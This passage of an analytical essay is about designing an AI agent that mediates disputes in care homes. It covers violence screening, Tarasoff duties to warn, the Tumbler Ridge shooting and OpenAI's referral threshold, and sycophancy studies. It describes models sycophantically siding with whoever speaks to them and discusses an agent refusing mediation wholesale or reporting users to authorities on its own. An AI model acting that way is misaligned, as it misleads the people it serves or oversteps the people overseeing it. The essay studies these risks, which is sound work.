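| Injury | 36% | 12% |
| Fear of the other party | 40% | 17% |
| Cases with at least three of four risk factors (violence, injury, fear, a weapon) | 53% | 26% |

Some of the gap comes from how the questions were asked. The general questionnaire asked only about "serious" injury, which people took to mean anything from concussion to a broken heart, and ten questions about violence give people more chances to say yes than one does. The trial also had no independent record of what had happened. But a mediator needs to know about danger, so giving people more chances to mention it is still an advantage.

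The extra information led staff to keep more high-risk cases out of joint mediation, in which both parties sit in one room. High-risk cases that the service's program officer turned away made up 21% of all cases with the MASIC, against 11% with the general questions. Of the four risk factors, fear best explained these decisions. But 94% of those who took the MASIC reported some kind of abuse, including psychological abuse. An agent that refused to mediate whenever someone reported abuse would refuse almost everyone, and the MASIC had no score for deciding which cases to refuse.

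*New, Free IPV Screening Tool Can Help Ensure that Mediation is Safe* (Feinstein, 2023) cites a survey in which only 11% of family mediators had screened for violence before mediating or seen the results of screening. Time is one obstacle. Resolution (2025), an association of family justice professionals, points out in its comments on a British *Draft Mediation Screening and Assessment Resource* that first meetings often last only 60 to 90 minutes and have much else to cover. An agent that is there all day can spread its questions over a week. Resolution also wanted the resource to state that its purpose is to judge whether mediation is suitable and safe, not to diagnose abuse. That limit is sensible for an agent too, since it can see that Ben is afraid without deciding whether he is a victim.

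The MASIC is for parents, so a care home would need its own version. The *Intimate Partner Violence Interview Guide* (2018), which West Virginia's courts publish, is a useful model. It starts with questions about how comfortable someone is with the other person in particular situations, such as being alone together or meeting in public, and then moves to concerns and fears. The agent could ask Ben how he feels about meeting Ada in the corridor, whether she has ever grabbed or pushed him, and whether he worries about what anyone might do if he talks about it. It would have to ask Ada the same questions about Ben, in a form she can answer. This version would need testing, particularly with people who cannot remember last week, before anyone relied on it.

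### The trial of mediation after serious violence

Finding violence does not settle whether to mediate. The Washington service used to send cases with a history of serious violence back to court. Holtzworth-Munroe, Beck and colleagues (2021), in *Intimate Partner Violence (IPV) and Family Dispute Resolution*, tested whether that was necessary, in what they believe was the first trial of its kind. They took cases that staff considered too violent for joint mediation and randomly sent 67 back to court, 64 to shuttle mediation and 65 to video mediation. In shuttle mediation, the mediator walked between parents in separate rooms, who never saw or spoke to each other. In video mediation, the parents were also in separate rooms but could see and hear each other on a screen, and either could turn the equipment off.

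*For Family Cases Involving Reports of Intimate Partner Violence* (Shack, 2021) reports that parents felt safer in mediation than in court. Of those who mediated, 87% thought the process had been appropriate for their case, against 76% of those who went to court. Court cases took three times as long to resolve, but shuttle mediation produced an agreement in only 43% of cases and video mediation in only 22%. Custody arrangements did not differ significantly between the groups. The final documents after mediation were more likely than court orders to cover how the parents should communicate (56% against 31%), but about as likely to include safety measures such as supervised handovers of the children.

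Most of the advantage had gone a year later. *Intimate Partner Violence and Family Dispute Resolution* (Holtzworth-Munroe, Applegate and colleagues, 2021), the follow-up study, found no significant differences in satisfaction, continuing violence, conflict or returns to court. Parents who had litigated reported more social support. Parents who had mediated by video reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than those in shuttle mediation. That difference could be due to chance, since the study made so many comparisons, but it is a reason not to put a frightened person on a video call with the person they fear. The trial had about 65 cases in each group, so it could have missed a moderate increase in violence.

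The study's conditions were unusually safe. Both parents in each case had agreed independently to take part, which happened in 58.6% of eligible cases (Holtzworth-Munroe and Beck, 2021, *Intimate Partner Violence and Custody Decisions*). The mediators had two extra days of training, the building had guards and a metal detector, and the mediation rooms had panic buttons. The researchers write that their results do not support requiring anyone to mediate, and show nothing about joint mediation.

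They also excluded cases of immediate danger and anyone staff judged incompetent to mediate, such as a person in acute psychosis. Ada might well have been excluded. The trial is more relevant to people who are afraid but can decide for themselves, like the woman with the car. An agent can speak to two people in separate rooms more easily than a human mediator can, but it can't provide the guards.

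### Whether refusing protects the weaker party

Opponents of mediation after violence argue that it treats two unequal people as equals. A frightened victim may give up what she needs, and a neutral mediator will not stop her. An abuser who dislikes what she says can punish her on the way home.

Supporters of mediation reply that a ban treats every victim as unable to speak up for herself, and they ask what process she would get instead. The Battered Women's Justice Project (2026) cites findings by the US Congress that courts often discount reports of abuse when the accused parent alleges "alienation", meaning that the other parent has turned the child against them. Congress also found that the abusive parent received custody in a third of cases in which a parent alleged abuse. Refusing to mediate can therefore send a victim to a court that is less likely to believe her.

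Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Some commentators whom Ballard and colleagues cite would decide by how intimidated the victim is at the time of mediation, rather than by whether there has ever been violence. This seems the better test for an agent if the agent first asks about specific acts, since a person who has learned to hide her fear will seem calm. The Washington trial counts against a blanket ban on mediation where both people are willing and well protected, but it doesn't support an agent talking a reluctant person into taking part.

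An agent that refuses to mediate also has duties. The Family Mediation Council (2025), which sets standards for family mediators in England and Wales, expects a mediator who finds mediation unsuitable to help people understand their next steps. In a care home, staff may decide the matter after a refusal without asking either resident, so the agent should make sure somebody hears the weaker party first. It should also be careful how it announces a refusal. If it tells the husband that his wife is afraid to disagree with him, he may punish her. It can say who will deal with the matter and give its reasons only to that person.

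### The Family Mediation Council's warning about AI

Mediators are wary of leaving such judgements to a machine. In November 2026 the Family Mediation Council urged separating couples not to rely on AI chatbots for life-changing decisions (*FMC News Releases*). The same month, Hilborne's *Family law AI tools “could make conflict worse”* (2026) covered a report warning that litigants' use of AI could undermine efforts to calm family disputes. The makers of Amica, an Australian AI tool for separating couples, had already limited it to amicable cases without family violence (University of Newcastle, *Using artificial intelligence to help sort out divorce*, 2022).

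The warning is addressed to couples. Some disputes in a care home, such as whose turn it is with a robot, are minor, but a change of room might change a resident's life. The Family Mediation Council's *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026) allows AI tools but calls human oversight critical, and asks mediators to consider safeguarding risks and obtain their clients' consent. This advice is written for the Council's members, but it also applies to care homes that want to use an agent. The agent could reasonably ask the screening questions and mediate small, reversible matters, while a person reviews the answers before any discussion of a lasting change.

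### Two pairs, two answers

The agent can put the same questions to each pair, in this order, and stop at the first answer that rules mediation out.

| Question | Ben and Cora, about the robot | Ada and Ben, about his door |
|---|---|---|
| Has either hurt or frightened the other, and could it happen again? | No | Yes, last night |
| When asked alone, does each want to talk it over? | Yes | Ben wants her kept out; Ada's answer changes |
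| Can each explain the choice in their own words? | Yes | Ben can; Ada cannot explain the risk |
| What would happen if one of them said no? | The care worker would draw up a timetable | Ben would stay afraid; Ada might lose her freedom to walk at night |

The conflict between Ben and Cora can be mediated. Cora is depressed and may give up her turn because she thinks she doesn't deserve it, so the agent should watch for this. If she says anything like that, the agent should pause the mediation and ask the care worker to see her.

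The agent should mostly not mediate between Ada and Ben. The first question rules out a joint talk about the door, and the answers to the others explain why separate rooms would not be enough. The agent should hand the matter to the nurse, who can assess Ada's capacity and bring in her daughter or an advocate. Ben can speak for himself. For tonight, the care worker can approve a temporary measure, such as a door alarm that alerts her when Ada comes near. Ada can still make one small choice herself. In the afternoon, when she is clearest, the agent can show her two lamps for the corridor and ask which one she likes.

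## Deciding when to tell someone outside

While Ada is choosing her lamp, Ben tells the agent in a private session that he now keeps his walking stick in bed and will hit her if she comes in again. He asks the agent not to repeat this. If the agent says nothing, Ben may hit Ada, and the blow could kill her. If it tells someone, Ben could lose the stick he needs to walk, be recorded as an aggressive resident and stop confiding in the agent.

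The usual rule favours Ben, because under the Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, a mediator keeps what parties say confidential unless they agree otherwise or the law requires disclosure. Other professions that depend on confidences have had to make exceptions for danger. The best-known comes from psychotherapy and concerns telling people outside the conversation who can prevent harm, such as a nurse or the police. Whether Ada should learn what Ben said is a separate question about secrets between the parties.

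### The Tarasoff rulings

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff, who had rejected him. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar so that a psychiatric hospital could take him in. Officers held him briefly, thought he was rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered staff to stop trying to detain him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and that October Poddar killed her.

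Her parents sued, and in 1974 the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist has a duty to warn the person in danger. In 1976, after a rehearing, it described a broader duty to protect. A therapist who concludes that a patient is seriously dangerous to someone, or who should have concluded this by the standards of the profession, must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A warning is one way to do that, and telling the police is another. The broader duty suits the care home better, because Ada might forget a warning within minutes. An alarm on Ben's door and a care worker who knows about the stick would protect her.

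The psychologist had told the police, but they did too little, and his own department then stopped him from trying again. An agent could fail in the same way if it reports a danger once and considers the matter closed.

Later courts widened the duty. In 1983 a federal appeals court held that assessing a patient's dangerousness includes consulting records of earlier violence, and in 2004 a California court held that a threat can trigger the duty even if the therapist hears of it from the patient's relative. Both rulings concern human clinicians, but an agent that has months of records and takes calls from Ben's family will often have the same kinds of information.

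In 1999, Canada's Supreme Court allowed a psychiatrist working for an accused man's lawyers to disclose a belief that the man was dangerous. The court asked whether there was a clear risk of death or serious injury to an identifiable person or group, and whether the danger was imminent. Ben's threat meets all of these conditions if he means it, since Ada walks most nights.

### Whether a duty to tell silences people

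Justice William Clark, dissenting in the 1976 case, argued that the duty could lead to more people getting hurt, because patients who expect their therapist to report them will stay away or hide their violent thoughts. Justice Stanley Mosk worried that therapists cannot predict violence well enough for a court to blame them for failing to.

Later research does not settle Clark's point. In 1996 the psychiatrist Renée Binder and the psychologist Dale McNiel published interviews with trainee psychiatrists, many of whom had warned a potential victim. In most cases the trainees thought the warning had done little harm to the treatment or had even helped it. But the interviews could not cover the people Clark had in mind, who never came for treatment. In a 2014 paper the economist Griffin Edwards compared homicide rates across American states as they adopted different versions of the duty, and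 estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%. His estimate could reflect the effect of patients who stayed away, but 5% is surprisingly large for a rule about therapy, and states that adopted the duty may have differed in other ways.

Ben cannot avoid the agent because it runs the building he lives in. If the duty to tell someone outside deters him, he will tell the agent less, and staff won't learn about the stick until he uses it.

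### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI had to make a similar decision about Jesse Van Rootselaar, a ChatGPT user who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. An automated system flagged her account, and human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her. In a letter to Canada's AI minister dated 26 February 2026, the company's vice president of global policy wrote that it had not found the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a referral (O'Leary, 2026).

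Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, wrote that the system had flagged her conversations several times and that the company's employees debated going to the police. A lawsuit by the province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian.

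On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and shot herself. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that 27 people were injured. When her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account after the ban and gave it to the police.

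O’Leary's letter sets out what the company had changed and what it promised to change:

- **Referral criteria.** Reviewers can now refer a user who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company had begun these changes some months earlier, and it said that under the new criteria it would refer the account it banned in June 2025.
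- **Police contacts.** OpenAI would set up direct points of contact with Canadian police.
- **Help for users.** ChatGPT would direct people in distress to services in their own country or region.
- **Returning users.** The company would get better at detecting banned people who open new accounts, and would periodically review the thresholds in its automated systems.

The old threshold required evidence that people rarely provide. Someone planning an attack may type violent fantasies for weeks and never mention a date. The new criteria correct for that, but it is easy to say in hindsight that this account would have been referred. The letter does not say how many other accounts would be referred to the police under the same criteria, or how many of those users would be harmless.

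### What governments and courts have done since

According to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*, Canadian ministers met OpenAI two days before the letter and left disappointed, and the justice minister threatened new legislation. In March, the AI minister asked Altman to have the company review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

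In June 2026 the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. The bill would make companies publish their criteria for notifying the police about users, if they have any, and the number of notifications they make, according to the law professor Geist's *Everything All At Once* (2026). It would not require companies to notify the police, but a review after five years would consider whether to make this compulsory. A new regulator could also issue guidance on when to contact the police, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*. The Canadian Press reported in *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) that British Columbia welcomed the bill but had wanted more. In early December the bill was still before a parliamentary committee, and MediaPolicy.ca expected changes in *The Safe Social Media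 Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

The bill would also require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or to harm themselves, and to direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a person. Geist regards this as the direct answer to Tumbler Ridge and says the bill's chatbot duties resemble those in California's SB 243 and New York's law on AI companions. These duties would apply to any system that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, which in Geist's reading includes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The agent in the care home might qualify too. If it broke off when Ben mentioned the stick, it should bring the care worker to his room, because ending the conversation alone would leave him frightened and no safer.

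Survivors of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, victims' families and the province of British Columbia have sued OpenAI in California for negligence. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court in September to dismiss dozens of these suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. On 3 December a judge ordered the release of most of the shooter's chat logs. OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law and an American statute that protects stored communications, but the judge found that it had not shown that the statute applies to ChatGPT (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). The ruling on public access to the logs leaves open whether a company that runs a chatbot owes strangers anything like a therapist's duty to protect.

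### How often a flag is right

A company that decides to report more often will mostly report harmless people, even if its detector is good. The reason is arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of people who are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous people the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless people it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is then

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

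Suppose that 1 in 10,000 users of an online service is dangerous, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Suppose the same detector is also used in care homes where 7.6% of residents are physically aggressive in a given month, as in the American survey of assisted living.

| | Online service | Care homes |
|---|---|---|
| People watched | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
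| Dangerous or aggressive | 100 | 76 |
| Caught | 90 | 68 |
| Missed | 10 | 8 |
| Harmless but flagged | 9,999 | 9 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 88% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. Online, more than 99 in 100 flags are for harmless people, because it screens so many of them. For half of the online flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless person in 11,000.

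Only the 7.6% comes from a study. The other figures are illustrative, and a real detector would have different error rates in the two places. The two columns also measure different things. "Physically aggressive" includes a shove at lunch, while the online figure is meant to represent people who might kill.

Human review helps a lot. If reviewers clear 99% of the harmless people whom the detector flags, and keep 90% of the dangerous ones, they pass on 81 dangerous people and about 100 harmless ones per million users. The share of flags that are correct rises from 0.9% to about 45%, but the process misses 19 dangerous people instead of ten. A service with 100 million users would produce about a million flags. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take roughly 100 people a year, which a large company can afford. The improvement will be smaller if reviewers make the same mistakes as the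 detector, such as overreacting to dark fiction.

How sure the agent should be before responding to a flag depends on how much harm the response could prevent or cause. If a response prevents harm *H* when the danger is real and causes harm *C* when it is not, it is worth making when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, where *p* is now the chance that this particular flag is right. When *H* is 100 times *C*, a 1% chance is enough. A flag that is probably wrong can therefore justify a low-risk step, such as having a trained person read the conversation. It seldom justifies sending armed police to a teenager's bedroom, where a false alarm can get someone hurt.

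In a care home with 30 residents, the detector would raise about two correct flags a month and one false flag every three or four months. After a false flag, a care worker usually just looks in on somebody who is asleep. The home can therefore set a low threshold for telling staff and a much higher one for calling the police.

### Who should make the call

An agent could alert the authorities itself. This is the fastest design, and it works when nobody is on duty or when the only person on duty is the source of the danger. But the agent cannot check in person whether a threat is real, and nobody would review its report before the police acted on it. Someone who wants a neighbour removed could tell the agent about an invented threat.

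OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rule out their models deciding on their own to tell someone outside. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public guidelines for model behavior, says a model should point out danger and suggest help when someone is at imminent risk. Without explicit instructions, however, the model must not act outside the conversation, for example by contacting the authorities. It also should not appoint itself an enforcer of law or morality. Anthropic's constitution accepts that it could in principle be right for Claude to report severe wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, once it has tried everything else. For now, it says Claude should treat this as basically ruled out, because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes would do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude may use a reporting channel set up by someone with the authority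 to do so.

Both positions allow an agent to call an ambulance or the police in an emergency, as the ladder of responses requires, if the home has told it to. The home has to give that instruction before an emergency happens, because installing an agent without saying whom it may call amounts to telling it not to call anyone.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, the operator's staff made the decision. Such staff can compare a case with thousands of others and consult specialists, but they don't know the user, see only what she typed, and work for a company that may want to avoid both bad publicity and complaints about surveillance. If the province's allegation is true, the staff closest to the evidence were right but were overruled.

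By default, a care agent should tell someone who is already responsible for the people involved. The care worker knows that Ben has never hit anyone. She can ask him about the stick, see how frightened he is, and have the alarm on his door working by evening. If the agent has misread a grim joke, she will find out quickly, and Ben will have no police record. The agent should tell her only what she needs to know, which is that Ben is afraid enough to keep a stick in bed and has said he will use it. It can leave out what he said about his late wife. Unless a delay would be dangerous, the agent should first tell Ben that it plans to speak to her and offer him the chance to do so himself.

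This design fails when the responsible person does nothing or is the source of the danger. In the Minnesota case, Gladys Lynch's daughter and several aides had told the people responsible, and Lynch still died. So each report needs a deadline and another person to contact if the deadline passes. If the alarm is not working by the evening, the agent calls the nurse on call. If the nurse does nothing either, the agent contacts someone outside the home whom the home has named in advance, such as the local authority's safeguarding team in England. When a resident says that a care worker has hit him, the agent reports it to someone other than that care worker. Managers may dislike letting an agent bypass staff, so regulators have good reason to require it.

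The same design needs different contacts in other settings. A school can name the staff member in charge of child protection. In a shelter for people fleeing violence, the agent has to be careful about contacting relatives, because a call to the wrong one could reveal where someone is hiding. A household is the hardest case, because a disabled woman may be afraid of her husband, who is responsible for both her and the agent's account.

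### The privacy objection

Geist opposes requiring AI companies to report private conversations to the police, because this would undermine privacy and encourage corporate surveillance. A company has to scan every conversation to find the few it must report. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion piece in the Epoch Times, makes the same objection to the bill as it stands. It argues that unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue give companies every incentive to do more than the law requires. The base-rate calculation strengthens this objection, since most of the people a cautious company reports would be harmless.

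The main reply is that the scanning already happens. OpenAI's system had scanned Van Rootselaar's messages, and human reviewers had read them, before anyone considered contacting the police. She had already lost her privacy from the company, and the remaining question was whether anyone outside it could act on what it knew. People also still go to therapy, although therapists' confidentiality has had an exception for serious danger for 50 years.

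That reply justifies a rare referral after careful review better than it justifies a general duty to report. A visit from the police is a further intrusion, and a much greater one than an automated scan. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's statement on the bill and constitutional rights, gives a useful standard: a law that lets the state search people must intrude on their privacy no more than is reasonably necessary for its purpose. Publishing the criteria and the number of referrals, as the bill proposes, would at least let outsiders judge whether companies meet that standard, although it would not have changed what OpenAI did in June 2025.

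The objection is in one way stronger in a care home, because Ben lives among the sensors and cannot leave them the way a ChatGPT user can close the program. Anything he does at night could become evidence, and he may have nobody else to talk to. The agent can reduce the intrusion by reporting specific dangers rather than moods, sending no transcripts, and deleting what it does not need. It should not search his private conversations for signs of trouble just because a manager is curious.

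### What to tell the parties beforehand

Ben should have known all this before he mentioned the stick. The agent should explain the limits of confidentiality before the first private session, in words that he can repeat back. It might say:

"I won't pass on most of what you tell me. If I think you or someone else could get badly hurt, I will tell the care worker, and I will try to tell you first. The home keeps a record of our talks. A court could ask to see it."

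The last two sentences are easy to leave out. The agent should know who can open its records, including the company that supplies it, and tell anyone who asks. After the December ruling on the ChatGPT logs, no agent can honestly promise that a conversation will always stay private. The agent also shouldn't say "this is just between us" to encourage a shy person to talk.

Some people will say less after hearing this warning. Ben might have kept quiet about the stick, which is a real drawback. But if he learns about the exception only when the care worker comes to ask about his threat, he will have good reason not to trust the agent again, and other residents will hear about it. The warning may also help people who want somebody to step in. A man who says he sleeps with a stick may be hoping someone will give him a lock or an alarm.

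Ada needs a shorter version each time, such as "If you might get hurt, I will tell the nurse." If she cannot follow even that, the agent should not treat her willingness to talk as permission to share what she says. It should pass on only what her safety and care require.

When the couple who share the car first set up the agent, it should give the explanation to both of them, so that the wife does not attract attention by asking. It must say exactly who would receive a report. If her husband is the only contact on the account, the agent should tell her so in private before she confides anything, and give her the number of a domestic abuse helpline that she can call from another phone.

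## Hearing every party, including those who cannot speak up

Once the parties know what the agent will keep private, it can ask them what happened and what they want. Ben will talk for half an hour. Cora will say she doesn't really mind about the robot. Ada may not remember opening Ben's door. An agent that only listens to whoever talks to it will have a detailed record of Ben's view and very little from the other two.

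### How mediators gather accounts

For *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates, for about an hour each. The mediators averaged 13.6 years of experience and specialized in workplace conflicts, divorces, business disputes and small claims, so their methods come from working with people who can mostly speak for themselves.

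Mediators often know very little about a case at first, so they interview each party before the mediation to learn the background and check that the person is safe and ready to take part. The parties then air their grievances, usually in a joint session in workplace and small-claims cases. Family and business mediators more often keep the parties apart because the parties are uncomfortable in the same room. One mediator prefers to begin with private meetings because a demand can have a cause that nobody would guess. His example was someone who wants the temperature changed and is really upset about an uncle who died of pneumonia.

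Thirteen of the 21 also use private sessions once talks are under way. People can admit things there without losing face in front of someone they don't trust. The mediator can also ask awkward questions, such as whether a party could pay what he is offering.

Seventeen mediators ask open questions, which a party cannot answer with yes or no. In the textbook example, two people quarrel over an orange, and the mediator who asks why each wants it may learn that one needs the pulp and the other the rind. Five described "looping", or summarizing back what a party has said. The agent should keep doing this until the speaker agrees with the summary. Suppose it asks Cora what her nights are like, and she says they are long. It replies that she would like company. She says not exactly, she would like to know that somebody would notice if she were in a bad way. The agent restates that, and she agrees.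 It now knows of a need that a regular visit from the care worker might meet as well as the robot does. Ada says yes to most things, so a correction from her would be much more informative than agreement.

Garcia Ayala and colleagues found that mediators face three struggles throughout their work. Much of what they do is invisible, such as chasing people for appointments and staying calm while they shout. One mediator said, "I aim to be the thermostat, not the thermometer." Mediators also have to improvise, since the roughly 40 hours of training usual in the United States do not cover many of the situations they meet. And because they have no authority over the parties, they have to steer them through persuasion and trust. An agent could take over much of the scheduling and note-taking. The third struggle is different for an agent because it has power over the parties from the start.

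The researchers also sketched three AI assistants for mediators, without building them, and concluded that any such agent must choose whose values take precedence. It could favour the values of the lead mediator, a co-mediator, the parties, the institution that hosts the talks or the client who pays, but any choice will go against at least one of them. For instance, an agent whose maker earns a fee for every agreement may come to favour whoever decides fastest. The argument rests on design sketches, but it applies even to taking notes. If the agent writes that everyone wants a quiet night, it has adopted the home's goal, and probably Ben's, and left out Ada, who wants to walk.

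### Taking the side of whoever is speaking

Language models tend to agree with the person they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured it in 11 models, including GPT-4o and others that are now several generations old. Their material included 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. Across all the material, the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did.

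Agreement of this kind makes quarrels harder to mend. In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model in an eight-turn chat. Those who got a sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who got a more critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologize, improve the situation or change their behaviour. In two further experiments, people imagined themselves in a written scenario, and willingness fell by 28% and 21%. The reply's tone, warm or machine-like, made no significant difference, and neither did whether people thought it came from a human or an AI. The effect was stronger in people who saw the adviser as objective, which is a problem for a mediator, who must look objective to be useful. The experiments measured what people said they would do, and the participants were American adults with an average age of 38, so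 the size of the effect in a care home is unknown.

An exploratory analysis in the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, also titled *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, suggests how this happens. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or address that person's point of view.

A mediator who talks to both parties can do this damage twice. If the agent tells Ben in private that he obviously needs the robot more, and then tells Cora the same, both will come to the joint session more convinced of their own case. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested whether models tell both sides they are right. They gave four models 1,000 pairs of posts, each pair describing one quarrel from opposing sides, and asked only for a verdict on whether the writer was at fault.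 DeepSeek-V4-Flash found neither writer at fault in 43% of pairs through its public chat interface and in 82.3% through its developer interface. On other measures, such as softening deserved criticism, the public interfaces were generally more sycophantic. A home therefore cannot rely on results from a different setup, even for the same model.

A mediator should not give verdicts, but an agent can take sides without giving one. *ELEPHANT* (2025), the benchmark behind that test, also measured whether models accept a user's framing of a situation, and they did so in 90% of responses. If Ben asks how to stop Ada breaking into his room and the agent answers with advice about locks, it has accepted that Ada is breaking in, when she is confused and looking for the toilet.

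Anthropic has tried to train sycophancy out of its models. Its paper *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships. People also pushed back more often about relationships than about other topics, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback, compared with 9% of those without. Anthropic identified ways people push back, such as criticizing Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and used them to build artificial conversations about relationships. In training, Claude wrote two answers to each, and a second copy of the model graded them against Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

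Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models trained this way, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6 in a hard test where each model had to continue real conversations in which earlier versions had already given in. Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, since much else changed between the two models. The test also used conversations with one user, so no one else gave the model a different account.

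The finding about pushback is the most useful one for the care home, because Ben will argue with a summary he dislikes and Ada will not. The agent should change its notes when Ben adds a fact, but not when he only repeats himself more forcefully. It can tell him that the night sounds frightening without saying that Ada had no right to be there. Before a private session ends, it can ask how the other person might describe the same events. If Ben answers that he has no idea what Ada wants, that is still some progress.

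### Missing the quiet party

Someone who is present and fully able to think can also go unheard. Parkinson's disease weakens control of the facial muscles, so a person may look blank whatever she feels. Even experienced caregivers misread this "mask" and see patients who have it as more depressed, less outgoing and less mentally able than patients without it, according to *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Pettinati and Arkin, 2018). Briggs, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen add that caregivers can mistake it for apathy or dishonesty.

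Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed a robot to sit between patient and caregiver and step in when either person's dignity was at risk. Shim and Arkin, in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, adapted the program from one they describe as restricting lethal force by military robots. It had six rules, each with its own trigger:

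- **Yelling:** the patient's voice stays well above its average loudness from the first few minutes.
- **Foul language:** the patient uses more than a set number of offensive words.
- **Interrupting:** the patient talks over the caregiver with more than an "uh-huh".
- **Silence:** the microphone picks up nothing from the patient for longer than a set time.
- **Leaving:** the patient is out of the seat for too long before the session ends.
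- **Danger:** either person may be at risk. This rule overrides the others.

Five of the six rules apply only to the patient's behaviour. A caregiver could shout, swear and talk over the patient for an hour, and the robot would do nothing unless someone was in danger. The rules came largely from clinical manuals about handling difficult patients, and they share the manuals' focus on the patient. The silence rule does detect when a patient is withdrawn, but its scripted response puts the burden on her. The robot turns its head towards her and either remarks that she is not speaking much and asks whether she feels bad, or asks her to answer the questions, when it could have asked the caregiver to wait.

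An occupational therapy expert who reviewed the rules warned that the robot's interventions must not blame patients, and Shim and Arkin made changes. According to Shim's project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, the team then showed recordings of simulated interventions to people aged 60 or over and interviewed them. *Could your next doctor's appointment be mediated by a robot?* (Torres, 2017) reports mixed reactions from the nine participants. They liked the emphasis on safety but disliked the robot's commanding, critical tone, worried about privacy and wondered whether both people would have consented to it. None of them wanted the robot to have the authority to judge patients, and one said they would smack a robot that told them to calm down. Nine people's reactions to videos cannot show whether the robot helps, but the participants were closer to its intended users than students would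 have been, and their complaint about blame matches the expert's.

The later design by Pettinati and Arkin watches both people for six kinds of trouble, including a caregiver who is inattentive or aggressive, a patient who withdraws, and a caregiver who does not respond to the patient's distress. The robot then responds to the most important problem, for example by encouraging the caregiver to empathize. Pettinati later compared a robot that intervened with one that ignored the conversation. Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Michael Pettinati* (2020) says the results show potential for improving communication, but gives no figures.

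A machine that judges feelings from faces and voices can make the same mistake as the caregiver. Garcia Ayala and colleagues give a worse example, in which a calm abuser looks cooperative and his traumatized victim looks unstable, so a system that trusts such signals sides with him. When someone is silent, the agent should therefore ask again and not assume what the person feels. After each session, it can check whether its notes record anything Cora wants, in her own words. If they don't, it can try again at a better time of day, or let her dictate a message when nobody is waiting for an answer.

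### When a party cannot give an account

If the agent asks Ada why she went into Ben's room, she may not know that she did. The agent therefore has to learn her side from other sources, each of which can be misleading.

The agent can watch what Ada does over several weeks without relying on her memory. The door sensors might show that she leaves her room at about two, heads for the toilet and takes the wrong turn only on nights when the corridor is dark. That would strongly suggest what she needs, but it wouldn't prove her motive, and the agent could as easily have found that she goes wherever there is a light. The record is also lopsided, because sensors log every time Ada enters Ben's room but miss what he said to her at lunch. Being watched has drawbacks too. Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care Monitoring and Companionship*, drew on the views of older people and their carers and discuss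 how a robot that monitors someone can create tension between them. The agent should decide beforehand what it wants to find out, such as what wakes Ada, and stop recording when it has an answer.

Simpler questions let Ada keep speaking for herself. "Do you need the toilet?", asked while she is standing in the corridor, is far easier to answer than a question about last night, but it can lead her to a particular answer. An either-or question is a little better, particularly if the agent reverses the order of the options another day to see whether she makes the same choice or just repeats the last words she heard.

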